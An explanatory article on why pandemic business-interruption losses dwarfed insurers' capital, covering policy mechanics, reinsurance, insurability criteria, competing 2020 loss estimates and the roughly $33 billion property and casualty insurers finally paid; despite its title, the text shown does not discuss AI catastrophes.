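# Why pandemic business-interruption losses exceeded global insurance capital, and whether an AI catastrophe would do the same

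## What does business-interruption insurance cover, and what is an insurer's capital?

Business-interruption (BI) insurance pays a firm for income it loses, and for costs it must keep paying, while it cannot operate. It is part of property and casualty (P&C) insurance, which covers property, vehicles, businesses and liability. In 2020 governments closed businesses in most countries at once to slow the spread of COVID-19. Schanz, Eling and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk*, put that year's lost output at $4.5 trillion and the capital of all the world's P&C insurers at about $1.6 trillion. They wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives, and concluded that private insurers could not have covered such a loss. Yet the industry stayed solvent and kept paying motor and liability claims throughout the lockdowns.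 Most BI policies did not cover closures without physical damage, so most of the lost income never became an insurance claim.

Lost output is also a different quantity from the loss that a BI policy insures, as the accounts of a single business show.

### What a policy pays

If a restaurant that sells $100,000 of meals a month closes, it stops spending $40,000 a month on ingredients, card fees, and wages for hourly staff. It still spends $50,000 a month on rent, loan payments, and salaries for the chef and manager, whom the owner wants to keep. The remaining $10,000 of sales would have been profit. A month's closure therefore costs the owner $60,000, which is the amount business-interruption insurance covers.

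An adjuster can reach that figure in two ways, which *The History and Development of Business Interruption Insurance* (Eckles, Hoyt and Marais, 2022) traces through a century of American policy forms (the insurer Chubb funded the research). The first adds the lost profit to the continuing costs, $10,000 plus $50,000. The second subtracts the costs that stopped from the lost revenue, $100,000 less $40,000. The results should agree, but disputes arise over which costs really continue, and wages are the hardest case. A 1929 policy format let American firms insure ordinary payroll separately, for up to 90 days, on the reasoning that a firm could replace those workers and might not keep them through a closure.

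Courts disagree on how much an insurer owes a restaurant that was already losing money, according to Claims Journal's *Business Income Insurance Covers Continuing Expenses Without Reduction for Insured’s Operating Loss* (2018). If a restaurant with the same costs sells only $80,000 a month, it loses $10,000. Some courts let the insurer subtract that loss from the $50,000 of continuing costs and pay $40,000, while others require it to pay the full $50,000.

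Early American policies avoided this calculation by paying a fixed sum per day. Henry Dalton, a Boston agent, introduced one in 1880 that paid 1/300 of an agreed value for each day of total closure. Firms often collected more than they had lost, and a flat daily sum worked poorly for seasonal businesses. In the early 1900s American insurers moved to paying the "actual loss sustained", which requires estimating what the firm would have earned without the interruption.

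That estimate is fairly easy after a fire in one building but much harder when the disaster has also changed the whole local economy. After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, a federal court refused a damaged boat store's claim for the extra sales it would have made to customers replacing lost equipment, but the same court allowed a chain of convenience stores to count its likely post-storm profits. Eckles and colleagues find that courts have kept applying both approaches, depending on the wording of the policy. The problem is reversed for a restaurant that burned down a week before a lockdown, because it would have had few customers even without the fire.

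Now let a kitchen fire close the restaurant for 90 days. Three terms of the policy settle what the insurer owes:

- The trigger is physical damage to the premises from a cause that the policy covers. Fire qualifies.
- The waiting period is commonly 72 hours, and the owner bears the loss for that time.
- The limit is the most the insurer will pay, here $150,000.

At $2,000 a day, the owner loses $180,000 over the 90 days. The waiting period reduces the payout by $6,000 and the limit reduces it by another $24,000, so the insurer pays $150,000 and the owner bears $30,000. The insurer pays only for losses during the "period of restoration", the time it takes to repair the property and make it ready for normal business. Many owners add extra expense cover, which pays for costs such as rent on a temporary site. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Small Business* describes a café that reopens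 elsewhere three weeks after a tornado. BI cover replaces its income for those three weeks, and extra expense cover helps pay for the temporary premises.

If a health officer closes the undamaged restaurant instead, the owner loses the same $2,000 a day, but the insurer will probably owe nothing under a standard policy. The State of New Jersey's *One-Page Summary* warns policyholders that a government shutdown may not trigger BI cover without physical damage. Many policies do include civil authority cover, which pays when officials bar access to the premises. American insurers began to offer it widely after the riots of the 1960s. It too requires damage, typically to a neighbouring property, and usually lasts only a few weeks.

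BI cover has a damage requirement because for most of its history it was an add-on to fire insurance. The requirement stayed when American insurers gained a stand-alone BI form in 1986. Some insurers sell non-damage BI, which pays without physical damage, for example after a closure order or a disease outbreak. The OECD's *Responding to the COVID‑19 and pandemic protection gap in insurance* describes it as a specialty product that few firms hold.

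### Premiums and capital

Suppose one insurer covers 10,000 restaurants like this one, and each has a 1 in 200 chance per year of a fire that costs the full $150,000. The expected loss, meaning the average yearly cost of claims including years with none, is $750 per restaurant. The premium has to be higher than that to cover ordinary fluctuation in claims, the chance that the insurer has misjudged the odds, and expenses (Biener and Eling, 2012, *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*). At a premium of $1,100, the insurer collects $11 million a year. If expenses take $2.5 million, $8.5 million is left for claims.

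In an average year, 50 fires lead to $7.5 million of claims, which the premiums cover. In a year with 70 fires, claims reach $10.5 million and the insurer is $2 million short. It pays the shortfall out of capital, which is its assets minus its liabilities (American insurers call it surplus). If it began the year with $5 million of capital, it ends with $3 million and stays in business.

Insurers collect premiums every year, but their capital takes years to rebuild once spent. They normally hold one pool of capital for all kinds of policy, so the capital that backs claims for restaurant closures also backs claims for car crashes, house fires and workplace injuries. A business-interruption loss large enough to exhaust it would leave those other customers with unpaid claims.

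How much cover a given amount of capital can support depends on how likely claims are to occur together. Fires in different restaurants start for unrelated reasons, so each year the many owners who have no fire pay for the few who do. The more restaurants the insurer adds, the closer its average claim per restaurant comes to the expected loss. Baruch Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, called this the insurance company's paradox in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984), because an insurer takes on other people's uncertainties and usually becomes more stable as it accepts more of them. He added that the paradox is only apparent, since it follows from the law of large numbers. The idea is ancient, and his article cites a Talmudic passage on donkey drivers in a caravan who insured one another.

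The $5 million is enough because the fires are unrelated, so a year with 70 of them would happen less than once a century. But the insurer has promised its 10,000 customers up to $1.5 billion in total, 300 times its capital, and it can keep that promise only if they do not all claim at once.

### One large fire and who pays for it

A single loss can be too big for one insurer even when it is unrelated to any other. In September 2013, a fire broke out at the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix's chip plant in Wuxi, China. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2016) put the property damage above $600 million and the BI loss above $200 million. Insurers paid $860 million for both, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms Joint Liability of Chengdu ENG*.

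Insurers prepare for such claims partly by sharing the policy. Four Korean insurers shared the 1.7 trillion won policy of the tyre maker Hankook when one of its plants burned in 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Insurers Compensate 1.7 Trillion Won for Hankook Tire Fire?* notes that they had also bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from Korean Re and others. Cutler and Zeckhauser say the purpose of reinsurance is to let insurers pass on concentrated risks and to place the largest ones with whoever can best bear them.

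Treaty reinsurance covers a whole class of policies, such as all of an insurer's car policies, while facultative reinsurance covers a single policy of high value (PropertyCasualty360, *What is reinsurance and how does it work?*, 2023). Either kind can be proportional or excess-of-loss. Under a proportional contract, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premium and pays the same share of every claim, so a reinsurer with two-thirds of a policy pays $400,000 of a $600,000 fire loss. Under an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays nothing until the loss passes a stated amount, called the retention, which the insurer covers itself.

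Excess-of-loss contracts divide a large loss into layers, each carried by one party. Suppose the owner of a plant about the size of the one in Wuxi has a single insurer and claims $800 million. The insurer pays the first $100 million, Reinsurer A pays the next $200 million, and Reinsurer B pays the $500 million above that. Reinsurer B has in turn bought cover from other reinsurers for anything it must pay beyond $200 million. This reinsurance for reinsurers is called retrocession.

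| Layer of the $800 million claim | Party that carries the layer | Cost after all recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | Insurer | Insurer: $100 million |
| $100 million to $300 million | Reinsurer A | Reinsurer A: $200 million |
| $300 million to $800 million | Reinsurer B | Reinsurer B: $200 million; retrocession sellers: $300 million |

The insurer owes the factory the full $800 million and collects $700 million from its reinsurers, so it needs them to be solvent when it has to pay. After a factory fire they usually are, because the fire doesn't cause their other customers to claim. Berliner points out that this sharing has limits, because only so many companies can take a share and each further transfer costs money, eventually more than the benefit of spreading the risk further.

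Contingent BI cover pays a firm for income it loses when a supplier or customer suffers damage, so a fire at a chip plant can also lead to claims from electronics makers far away. The Casualty Actuarial Society used the Wuxi fire to show how hard it is for insurers and reinsurers to estimate accumulation, the build-up of many claims from one event across an insurer's policies.

### When is a risk insurable?

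In his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, Berliner proposed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can take on a risk. Researchers still use these criteria, sorted into three groups. The table uses Biener and Eling's version.

| Group | Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of losses | Losses are independent of one another and predictable |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive it |
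| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss exposure | The pool of insured risks is large |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive |
| Market | Insurance premium | It covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | Buyers find them acceptable |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover is consistent with the values of society |
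| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover |

Moral hazard is the tendency of people with insurance to take less care, and adverse selection is the tendency of those most at risk to be the keenest buyers. Biener and Eling replaced Berliner's fourth criterion, that losses be frequent, with a requirement for a large pool. Berliner's version is still relevant to rare disasters such as pandemic closures, which also cause large losses. Hammond and Shapiro (1986) observed in *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* that small, frequent losses are generally easier to insure because they are easier to predict.

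Khanna, Fannin and Wei (2021), in *On Insurability and Transfer of Pandemic Business Interruption Risk*, note that cover often exists for risks that fail some of the criteria for insurability, usually with support from public funds. They discuss American flood and terrorism insurance as precedents. Schanz and colleagues' rule that a risk is uninsurable if it fails even one criterion is therefore stricter than practice. The criteria work better as a checklist of what would have to change for a risk to become insurable.

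Schanz and colleagues consider two criteria most relevant to pandemic closures: losses must be independent, and the insurer must be able to survive the maximum loss. A hailstorm over a small town fails the first because it damages every roof at once, but it meets the second because a national insurer can pay for all of them. A closure order that covers all 10,000 restaurants fails both, because every owner claims in the same month and the claims could total $1.5 billion against $5 million of capital.

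Insurers cannot reduce the number of restaurants a closure order affects, but they can reduce their maximum loss by promising to pay each restaurant less. If the insurer capped its payment for closure orders at $500 per restaurant, the worst case would be $5 million, and it would survive that loss in a year with average fire claims. But $500 would cover only six hours of an owner's lost income, so the policy would hardly meet the requirement that buyers find the limits acceptable.

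## How large were the losses, and how large was the capital?

During the pandemic, four organisations estimated how much businesses were losing: a trade association and a rating agency for the United States, the OECD for 28 countries, and the Geneva Association for the whole world. Their estimates are the main evidence that insurers could not have replaced the lost income. At most of the estimated rates, a few months of losses would have equalled the insurers' capital. But the organisations measured different things, and the largest figures correspond least to what a business-interruption policy pays.

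### Four estimates

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group whose members write nearly 60% of US property and casualty insurance, published the first estimate on 26 March 2020. *Insurance Perspective on COVID-19* put the losses of American firms with up to 100 employees at $220–383 billion a month. All US home, car and business insurers together had about $800 billion of capital. Twelve days later, *American Property Casualty Insurance Association Releases New Business Interruption Analysis* raised the range to $255–431 billion. In May, *Testimony of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association* (2020), given to New York legislators, put monthly losses at $52–223 billion for small firms that had some business-interruption cover and $1–1.1 trillion for American firms of every size, with or without cover.

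Hartwig, Gordon and Eisenhuth (2021), two of whom worked for APCIA, list the assumptions behind the small-business range in *Consumer Behavior, the Macroeconomy, and the Uninsurability of Pandemic-Related Business Income Losses*. APCIA assumed that the average firm had annual revenue of $2 million and a 7% profit margin. It also assumed that insurers would pay for lost profit, payroll and benefits, and extra expenses because the virus exclusions and the requirement for physical damage had been struck out. According to Reuters, which examined the estimate in June 2020, APCIA also assumed that the pandemic would hit 60% to 90% of small firms.

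AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, estimated in May 2020 what insurers would owe if legislators overrode their policy wording. InsuranceNewsNet's *Two Months of Retroactive Business Interruption Coverage Could Wipe Out Half* (2020) gives the result as $150–200 billion a month for firms with fewer than 100 employees. Two months of claims would cost insurers 37–50% of their capital after tax, counting only the $633 billion held by companies with some exposure to business property policies. Before tax, the claims come to $300–400 billion, or 47–63% of that capital. The lower published percentages follow if insurers deduct the claims from profits taxed at the federal rate of 21%. An insurer with no profits to deduct them from would bear the full amount.

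The OECD used a Statistics Canada survey that asked firms how their revenue in April 2020 compared with April 2019. It calculated the average fall in each sector, from 11.7% in farming, forestry and fishing to 41% in hotels and restaurants, and applied those rates to the same sectors in 27 other countries. It estimated that a month of strict lockdown cost firms in the 28 countries $1.7 trillion of revenue. Assuming that lockdowns elsewhere hurt each sector as much as Canada's did may understate losses in the United States, where one estimate found that small firms lost 38% of their revenue, compared with 25.5% for Canadian firms overall.

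Schanz and colleagues compared the industry's capital with $4.5 trillion of lost output, a figure that came from the World Bank's 2020 forecast that the world economy would shrink by 5.2%. They estimated the capital themselves, and it was about the same size as yearly property and casualty premiums, which were $1.6 trillion. They estimated business-interruption (BI) premiums at $25–30 billion a year by assuming that BI makes up 20–25% of the $115 billion that firms worldwide pay for commercial property insurance.

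| Estimate | What it counts | Loss per month | Capital | Months until the loss equals the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APCIA, 26 March 2020 | US firms with up to 100 staff | $220–383 billion | $800 billion (US) | 2.1–3.6 |
| APCIA, 7 April 2020 | The same firms | $255–431 billion | $800 billion (US) | 1.9–3.1 |
| APCIA, 13 May 2020 | Small US firms with some BI cover | $52–223 billion | $800 billion (US) | 3.6–15 |
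| APCIA, 13 May 2020 | All US firms | $1–1.1 trillion | $800 billion (US) | 0.7–0.8 |
| AM Best, May 2020 | Claims from small US firms | $150–200 billion | $633 billion (US, exposed to BI) | 3.2–4.2 before tax |
| OECD, from April 2020 data | Revenue in 28 countries | $1.7 trillion | $1.6 trillion (world) | 0.9 |
| Schanz and colleagues, October 2020 | World output | $375 billion, averaged over the year | $1.6 trillion (world) | 4.3 |

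The third row has the widest range, and the industry quoted only one end of it. In *Uninsurability of Mass Market Business Continuity Risks from Viral Pandemics*, a white paper that APCIA sent to state insurance regulators, Hartwig (2020) warned that claims from insured small firms could exhaust the industry's capital "in as few as 3.6 months". If claims were at the low end of the same estimate, it would take more than 15 months.

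Schanz and colleagues divide 2020 losses of $4.5 trillion by annual BI premiums of $30 billion and conclude that insurers would need 150 years of premiums to pay for that year. But almost all of the $30 billion paid for cover against interruptions after fires and other physical damage. Insurers had charged almost nothing to cover closure orders, so the ratio mainly reflects how little pandemic cover they had sold. Schanz and colleagues also say that industry experts expect a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. Spread over 35 years, $4.5 trillion comes to $129 billion a year, about 8% of what the world already pays for P&C insurance. That would be a heavy charge, and insurers would need to add a return on capital, but it is far smaller than the 150-year figure suggests. The greater difficulty is that the whole $4.5 trillion could fall due in the first year, when insurers could pay it only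 from capital.

APCIA's premium ratios also depend on which premiums it counted. On 7 April it said that small firms were losing 43 to 72 times the monthly premiums for commercial property insurance, which it put at about $6 billion. Three weeks later, *Property Casualty Trade Group Updates Business Interruption Analysis* gave a multiple of 50 to 100. The estimated loss was the same, but APCIA had counted a narrower set of premiums, totalling $4.5 billion.

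### How much of the loss could a policy cover?

The restaurant from the previous section shows how much revenue, GDP and an insurable loss can differ. It loses $100,000 of sales in a month's closure. Suppose it normally spends $25,000 of that on ingredients. The OECD's method would count the restaurant's $100,000 and the $25,000 its suppliers lose. GDP, which measures spending on final goods and services, would fall by at most $100,000, and by less if customers bought groceries instead. The restaurant's BI claim would still be $60,000. The suppliers might have claims too, but only for their own profits and continuing costs. Schanz and colleagues concede in a footnote that lost output is not a perfect proxy for what businesses lose.

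Payroll is the largest uncertainty in that conversion. APCIA counted it as an insured cost, which makes sense if firms keep their workers through the closure, but many did not. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% two months later as employers cut 22.4 million jobs, and BI insurance does not normally cover wages that a firm has stopped paying. But owners who knew that an insurer would cover wages might have laid off fewer people, which would have made claims larger.

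The share of firms that closed matters just as much, and APCIA's range allows a rough estimate of its effect. If the $255 billion assumes that 60% of small firms closed and the $431 billion assumes 90%, then closing every small firm would cost $425–479 billion a month. Almost all of the difference between APCIA's two figures therefore comes from the guess about how many firms would close. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reported that 43% of small businesses surveyed during the first lockdowns had temporarily closed. At that rate, the monthly loss is $183–206 billion, about half of APCIA's upper figure. This is probably somewhat low, since APCIA also counted firms that were "substantially" closed, such as a restaurant that sold only takeaway meals.

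Most small firms had no BI insurance. The OECD estimates that about 30% of American businesses had cover, as did about half of small and medium-sized French firms. *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021), by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation, applied a range of 30–40% to APCIA's estimate to get an insured exposure of $76.5–172.4 billion a month. This assumes that insured and uninsured firms lost the same amount on average. If larger firms are more likely to buy cover, as seems plausible, the insured share of losses would be higher than the insured share of firms.

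Lawrence Powell, an insurance professor at the University of Alabama, reached a similar figure. He told Reuters that insurers might owe at most $120 billion a month if half of small firms had cover. Tyler Leverty, of the University of Wisconsin, counted only firms whose policies did not explicitly exclude pandemics and said the bill "would be in the millions per month". His estimate is much lower because it covers what insurers owed under the contracts they had sold, whereas Powell estimated what they might owe if the exclusions did not apply. Powell's estimate is the relevant one for judging whether pandemic closures are insurable.

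The cause of the lost sales also matters, and the industry changed its explanation of it. In the 2020 white paper, Hartwig blamed most of the losses on the deliberate actions of policymakers. By September 2021, Hartwig and colleagues argued that customers' fear, rather than closure orders, had caused most of the losses. They cited research by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, who found that visits to businesses fell by 60% and that legal restrictions accounted for only a small part of the fall. Hartwig used both explanations to argue that pandemic losses are uninsurable. But the second also implies that insurers would owe less under a policy that pays only when officials order a closure. Such a policy would pay nothing to a shop that stayed open but had few customers. Depending on its wording, it might also let the insurer deduct sales that a closed shop would have lost anyway.

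Government support reduced what firms finally lost. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, the main American scheme for small businesses, lenders made about 5.2 million loans worth $525 billion in 2020. According to a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland analysis that Hartwig and colleagues cite, about 76% of small businesses received one, and the loan typically covered 97% of ten weeks' payroll. The government was paying costs that BI insurance would have paid, so a test of whether insurers could have replaced the government should not subtract all of this support from the insurable loss.

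### Did independent estimates support APCIA?

APCIA's figure had political uses from the start. Carrier Management (2020), a trade publication, described the association as "aggressively lobbying" for federal relief while opposing bills that would make insurers pay retroactively for closures. Reuters reported that the Washington, D.C., city council discussed the $255–431 billion estimate and then shelved such a bill after members said they feared a long court fight and insurer failures. APCIA told Reuters that it stood by its numbers.

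That range includes firms with no BI policy, as APCIA's testimony states. Hartwig's white paper justified including them by saying that some states had proposed payment whether or not a firm had bought cover. But the OECD says the state bills applied to businesses that already had BI insurance. APCIA's lower range of $52–223 billion was the right one for those bills.

Other authors repeated the larger range without measuring the losses independently, which made it look better supported than it was. Gron and Tsvetkov (2020), consultants at AlixPartners, multiplied it by a month and a half to get potential claims of $383–647 billion. Kousky, Collier and colleagues, in *Preserving Small Business in the Aftermath of the Coronavirus Catastrophe*, quoted it as a share of insurers' assets. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation adjusted it for take-up and noted that APCIA seemed to have made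 the estimate early in the pandemic, when losses were probably at their worst.

APCIA's testimony credits AM Best with an estimate of $294 billion a month in losses for all small firms, which falls inside APCIA's range. AM Best's figure of $150–200 billion for insurers' costs is consistent with that total if half to two-thirds of the losses fell on firms with business-interruption cover. Other sources report that only 30–40% of firms had this cover, so AM Best's figures support APCIA on the size of the total loss but may overstate the insured part.

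APCIA's figure of $1–1.1 trillion for all firms also appeared to have support at the time. *The Cost of COVID-19*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, forecast that the first two months would cost $2.14 trillion of US GDP, or $1.07 trillion a month. It used data on each industry's reliance on digital work to predict how badly a shutdown would hurt that industry. The official statistics that followed showed far smaller losses.

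### What GDP did in the end

US GDP fell to an annual rate of $19.52 trillion in the second quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2020). That was $2.04 trillion below the first quarter, which was itself almost $0.2 trillion below the fourth quarter of 2019. Divided by twelve, the combined shortfall is $186 billion a month, about a tenth of normal output. APCIA's figure for all firms would have been more than half of that shortfall.

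The comparison is a little unfair to APCIA, because a three-month average understates the worst weeks of April, and GDP is a net figure, in which supermarkets' gains offset some of restaurants' losses. Government spending also supported GDP. Even so, losses of $1 trillion a month are hard to reconcile with a net fall of $186 billion. APCIA's range for small firms alone, $255–431 billion, is also higher than the fall in the whole economy's output.

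The fall was also short. BEA reported that GDP recovered by $1.64 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter. That left it about $49 billion a month below its level at the end of 2019. Over the second and third quarters, the United States produced roughly $700 billion less than it would have at its late-2019 rate. That is slightly less than the $800 billion of capital that APCIA expected losses to exceed in a single month.

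A widely used comparison of lost output with insurance capital overstated the loss by treating an annualised rate as the actual fall. Hartwig (2021), in *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk*, told a Senate subcommittee that a one-third annualised decline in GDP equated to about $7 trillion of activity, nearly eight times the capital of US property and casualty insurers. The BEA did report an annualised decline of 32.8%, but that is how far output would have fallen if it had kept dropping at the same pace for four quarters. Output actually fell by 9.5% from one quarter to the next, which made the quarter's production about $510 billion lower, one-fourteenth of Hartwig's figure.

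The correction to the world forecast is smaller. Schanz and colleagues used a 5.2% contraction in world output for 2020, but by April 2021 the International Monetary Fund put it at 3.3%. On the same base, this reduces the lost output from $4.5 trillion to about $2.9 trillion. The World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026) still ranks 2020 as the deepest and most synchronised of the five global recessions since 1960.

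But the contraction is the fall in output from 2019 to 2020, while an adjuster compares a firm's income with what it would have earned in the same months without the interruption. If the world economy would otherwise have grown by 3%, the shortfall was 6.3%, or about $5.4 trillion. So the original $4.5 trillion is within a reasonable range for lost output, although the forecast behind it was too pessimistic. Larger totals cover more than one year. For example, Hartwig and colleagues quote an International Monetary Fund figure of $28 trillion, which includes lost output through 2025.

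### How much capital was there to pay with?

Estimates of the world's P&C capital differ by a quarter even within one organisation. The Geneva Association put it at $1.6 trillion, and six months later its report *Public-Private Solutions to Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Jarzabkowski and colleagues, 2021) put the capital of "global non-life insurers" at $2 trillion. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the non-life sector includes health insurance and P&C does not (Swiss Re Institute, 2025). The second report also relied on sources from 2019, before the pandemic.

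Only part of that capital backs BI policies. Hartwig says insurers that sell BI hold "significantly less than half" of the American industry's capital, or less than $400 billion. AM Best's figure of $633 billion is much higher because it includes all the capital of every company exposed to business property policies, even companies that mainly insure homes and cars. Including all of it is reasonable because an insurer's capital is a single pool, but that pool also backs many other policies. Hartwig estimates that the industry's $800 billion backs about $100 trillion of insured exposure across the American economy.

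Insurers have far more assets than capital, but most of those assets are already needed for other claims. Kousky and colleagues calculated that one month of the losses APCIA estimated would equal 10–20% of US property and casualty insurers' assets. The same losses would equal 28–54% of their capital.

A pandemic can also shrink insurers' capital just as claims arrive. In its May 2020 testimony, APCIA said falling markets had already cost US insurers $87 billion of capital, and it expected another $40–80 billion of COVID-19 claims on policies other than BI. Insurers also could not spend all their capital and keep operating. AM Best warned that two months of mandated payments would lower many insurers' credit ratings by several notches.

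The industry is larger now. The Swiss Re Institute puts annual P&C premiums at $2.4 trillion, up from the $1.6 trillion that Schanz and colleagues used, and Allianz (2026) estimates €2.32 trillion for 2025. If capital has grown in step with premiums, it is now roughly $2.4–3 trillion. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with the *Global Insurance Market Report 2025*, in which the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) found solvency stable and expected non-life insurers to stay strongly capitalised.

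Brokers estimate reinsurers' capital directly. Aon put it at $790 billion worldwide at the end of March 2026, in *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026), and at about $800 billion three months later, according to Global Reinsurance (2026). Gallagher Re, which counts only capital dedicated to reinsurance, put it at $648 billion at the end of 2025, up 11% in a year, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026). Neither broker's estimates should simply be added to the total for P&C insurers, since some companies sell both insurance and reinsurance.

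This growth does not make a repeat of 2020 much easier to insure. The Swiss Re Institute finds that property and casualty premiums have grown in line with world GDP or somewhat faster, so the income that a global closure would interrupt has grown too.

### A range for the insurable loss

These corrections allow a rough estimate of what insurers would have owed in 2020 if BI policies had covered pandemic closures. World output was $2.9 trillion lower than in 2019 and $5.4 trillion lower than it would have been with normal growth. BI insurance would replace perhaps 50–60% of that loss. The OECD assumed cover for half of lost revenue when it priced a pandemic scheme, and the closed restaurant would claim 60%. If every firm in the world had cover, insurers would owe $1.4–3.3 trillion. Because many firms are uninsured, the table uses American and French take-up rates to estimate the share of losses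 that fall on insured firms.

| Share of losses with BI cover | Insurable loss in 2020 | As a share of $1.6–2 trillion of capital |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1.4–3.3 trillion | 71–204% |
| Half, as among smaller French firms | $0.7–1.6 trillion | 36–102% |
| 30%, as in the United States | $0.4–1.0 trillion | 21–61% |

The estimate is crude, with errors in both directions. World output includes government services and housing, which no BI policy covers, and real policies have waiting periods and limits, so the bill would be smaller. But GDP is a net figure, and governments spent heavily to support it, so the gross losses of the firms that suffered were larger than the fall in output.

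If every business had been insured, losses would have exceeded global insurance capital under most of these assumptions. At 2020 take-up, they would have exceeded it only if half of all losses were covered and every other assumption was at its most pessimistic. Insurers would still have been in serious trouble. If the companies that sell business-interruption cover hold half of that capital, or $0.8–1 trillion, even 30% take-up could exhaust their share at the upper end of the loss estimates.

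The American figures give a similar result. With 43% of small firms closed and 30–40% of them insured, claims come to about $55–82 billion a month. Three months of claims would total $165–246 billion, which is 21–31% of the industry's $800 billion in capital, or 41–62% of $400 billion, Hartwig's ceiling for the capital of BI insurers. Claims from larger firms would add to these totals.

Industry totals also overstate the capital available to pay any given claim, because each insurer pays only its own customers. AM Best thought insurers specialising in small and medium-sized businesses were most at risk. Such an insurer could fail within weeks while a car insurer, whose customers were driving less and having fewer accidents, still had all its capital.

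## How much did insurers pay, and why so little?

By the end of 2021, insurers had recorded about $44 billion in COVID-19 losses across all types of policy. If every business-interruption (BI) policy in force in 2020 had covered pandemic closures, they might have owed $0.4–1.0 trillion on those policies alone, even at American take-up rates. Most BI policies did not cover closures without damage, and limits capped payouts on the rest. American courts mostly accepted insurers' reading of that wording, while British courts ruled largely for policyholders, and insurers there paid tens of thousands of claims.

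### The final count

Forecasts in 2020 varied widely. In May, the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that the pandemic could cost P&C insurers more than $100 billion (Meckbach, 2021). A month later, Milliman's *Themes emerging from Q1 2020 earnings releases for non-life insurance companies* (2020) cited a Dowling Partners forecast of $40–80 billion if courts and governments did not override BI wording. Other forecasts that year put BI claims at $20–40 billion and claims on all kinds of policy at about $55 billion.

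Insurers' actual losses were near the bottom of these ranges. *COVID-19 the third costliest catastrophe event for re/insurers, says Howden* (Gallin, 2022) reports that the broker Howden had counted $44 billion by September 2021, including life insurance. Howden's figures from a year later appear to be the latest worldwide count. The Insurer's *Howden* (2022) gives about $35 billion for 2020, 90% of it from P&C insurers, and, for 2021, $8 billion of life claims and $1.5 billion of P&C claims. P&C insurers and their reinsurers therefore lost about $33 billion, roughly 2% of the industry's capital. That total includes heavy payments for cancelled events as well as BI.

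Some of the $33 billion was money insurers had set aside for claims they expected but had not yet received. A year after the pandemic began, such reserves made up 68% of COVID-19 losses at a group of European reinsurers, compared with 49% for property and casualty business generally. Howden expected reinsurers to release some of this money if the claims did not arrive, so the final payments may be lower. Aon had warned in *COVID-19 losses per geography and risk class* that lawsuits could delay a final figure by five years.

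### What the policies covered

The requirement for physical damage ruled out most claims. Many American policies also had a virus exclusion, introduced after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03. SARS infected about 8,400 people and killed about 800, but it cost the world economy an estimated $30–100 billion, partly because of quarantines, school closures and travel restrictions. Gron and Tsvetkov (2020), in *History Can Inform Pandemic Biz Interruption Insurance Cases*, explain that insurers learned from SARS how much measures against a disease can cost, and that many economies can incur those costs at once. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published an exclusion for loss caused by "any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" capable of causing illness. Many insurers, but not all, adopted it or something similar.

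Either the damage requirement or the virus exclusion could defeat a claim on its own. A restaurant whose policy had no virus exclusion still had to show physical loss or damage, and one that persuaded a court to treat its closure as a physical loss could still lose if its policy had the exclusion.

A few insurers sold pandemic cover. According to the OECD, one product had been available since 2018, but almost nobody bought it.

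| Place | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Policy wordings of 84 insurers | 2 covered a pandemic in their base policies; 15 more offered limited cover as an add-on |
| France | Policyholders of about 20 insurers | 2.6% had explicit cover; 4.1% had unclear wording |
| United Kingdom | Hospitality firms' answers from their insurers | Positive for under 1% of hospitality businesses, 3% of innkeepers, and 4% of beer and pub businesses |
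| United States | BI claims closed by November 2020 | Insurers paid under 2% |

The American figure probably understates the share of claims that insurers eventually paid, because an insurer can reject a claim faster than it can investigate and settle one. But it leaves out owners who never filed. George Sizemore, who owned a darts and games shop in Virginia Beach, told Reuters that the closure had cost $40,000 in revenue. Sizemore's insurance agent had said a claim would be pointless, and Sizemore could not afford a lawyer.

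Some European insurers made payments that their policies did not require. In Bavaria, they offered hospitality businesses 10–15% of the normal daily cost of an interruption, and French insurers promised €400 million to a government solidarity fund. The French supervisor nevertheless reminded insurers not to pay claims for losses outside the cover they had sold.

### Why limits set the worst case

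Even where a policy covers closures, its limit caps the payout however long the closure lasts. Suppose an insurer has promised each of 10,000 restaurants up to $20,000 for a closure order, and each restaurant loses $60,000 a month. A three-month lockdown would cost the owners $1.8 billion and a year-long one $7.2 billion. In either case the insurer would owe $200 million, which is the sum of its policy limits and the most it could have to pay.

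Estimates based on lost income can exceed anything insurers could owe. Gron and Tsvetkov acknowledge that their estimate of potential claims ignores limits, deductibles and policy wording. When Howden's count passed $40 billion, its head of analytics, David Flandro, said that claims were "pretty much exhausting what was underwritten" for cancelled events and closure orders. If he was right, a longer pandemic would have added only a little to insurers' losses, even though it would have cost the economy much more.

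A limit lets an insurer calculate its worst-case loss, but the insurer may still be unable to afford it. In the example, that loss is $200 million, which is 40 times the $5 million of capital that was enough to insure 10,000 restaurants against unrelated fires.

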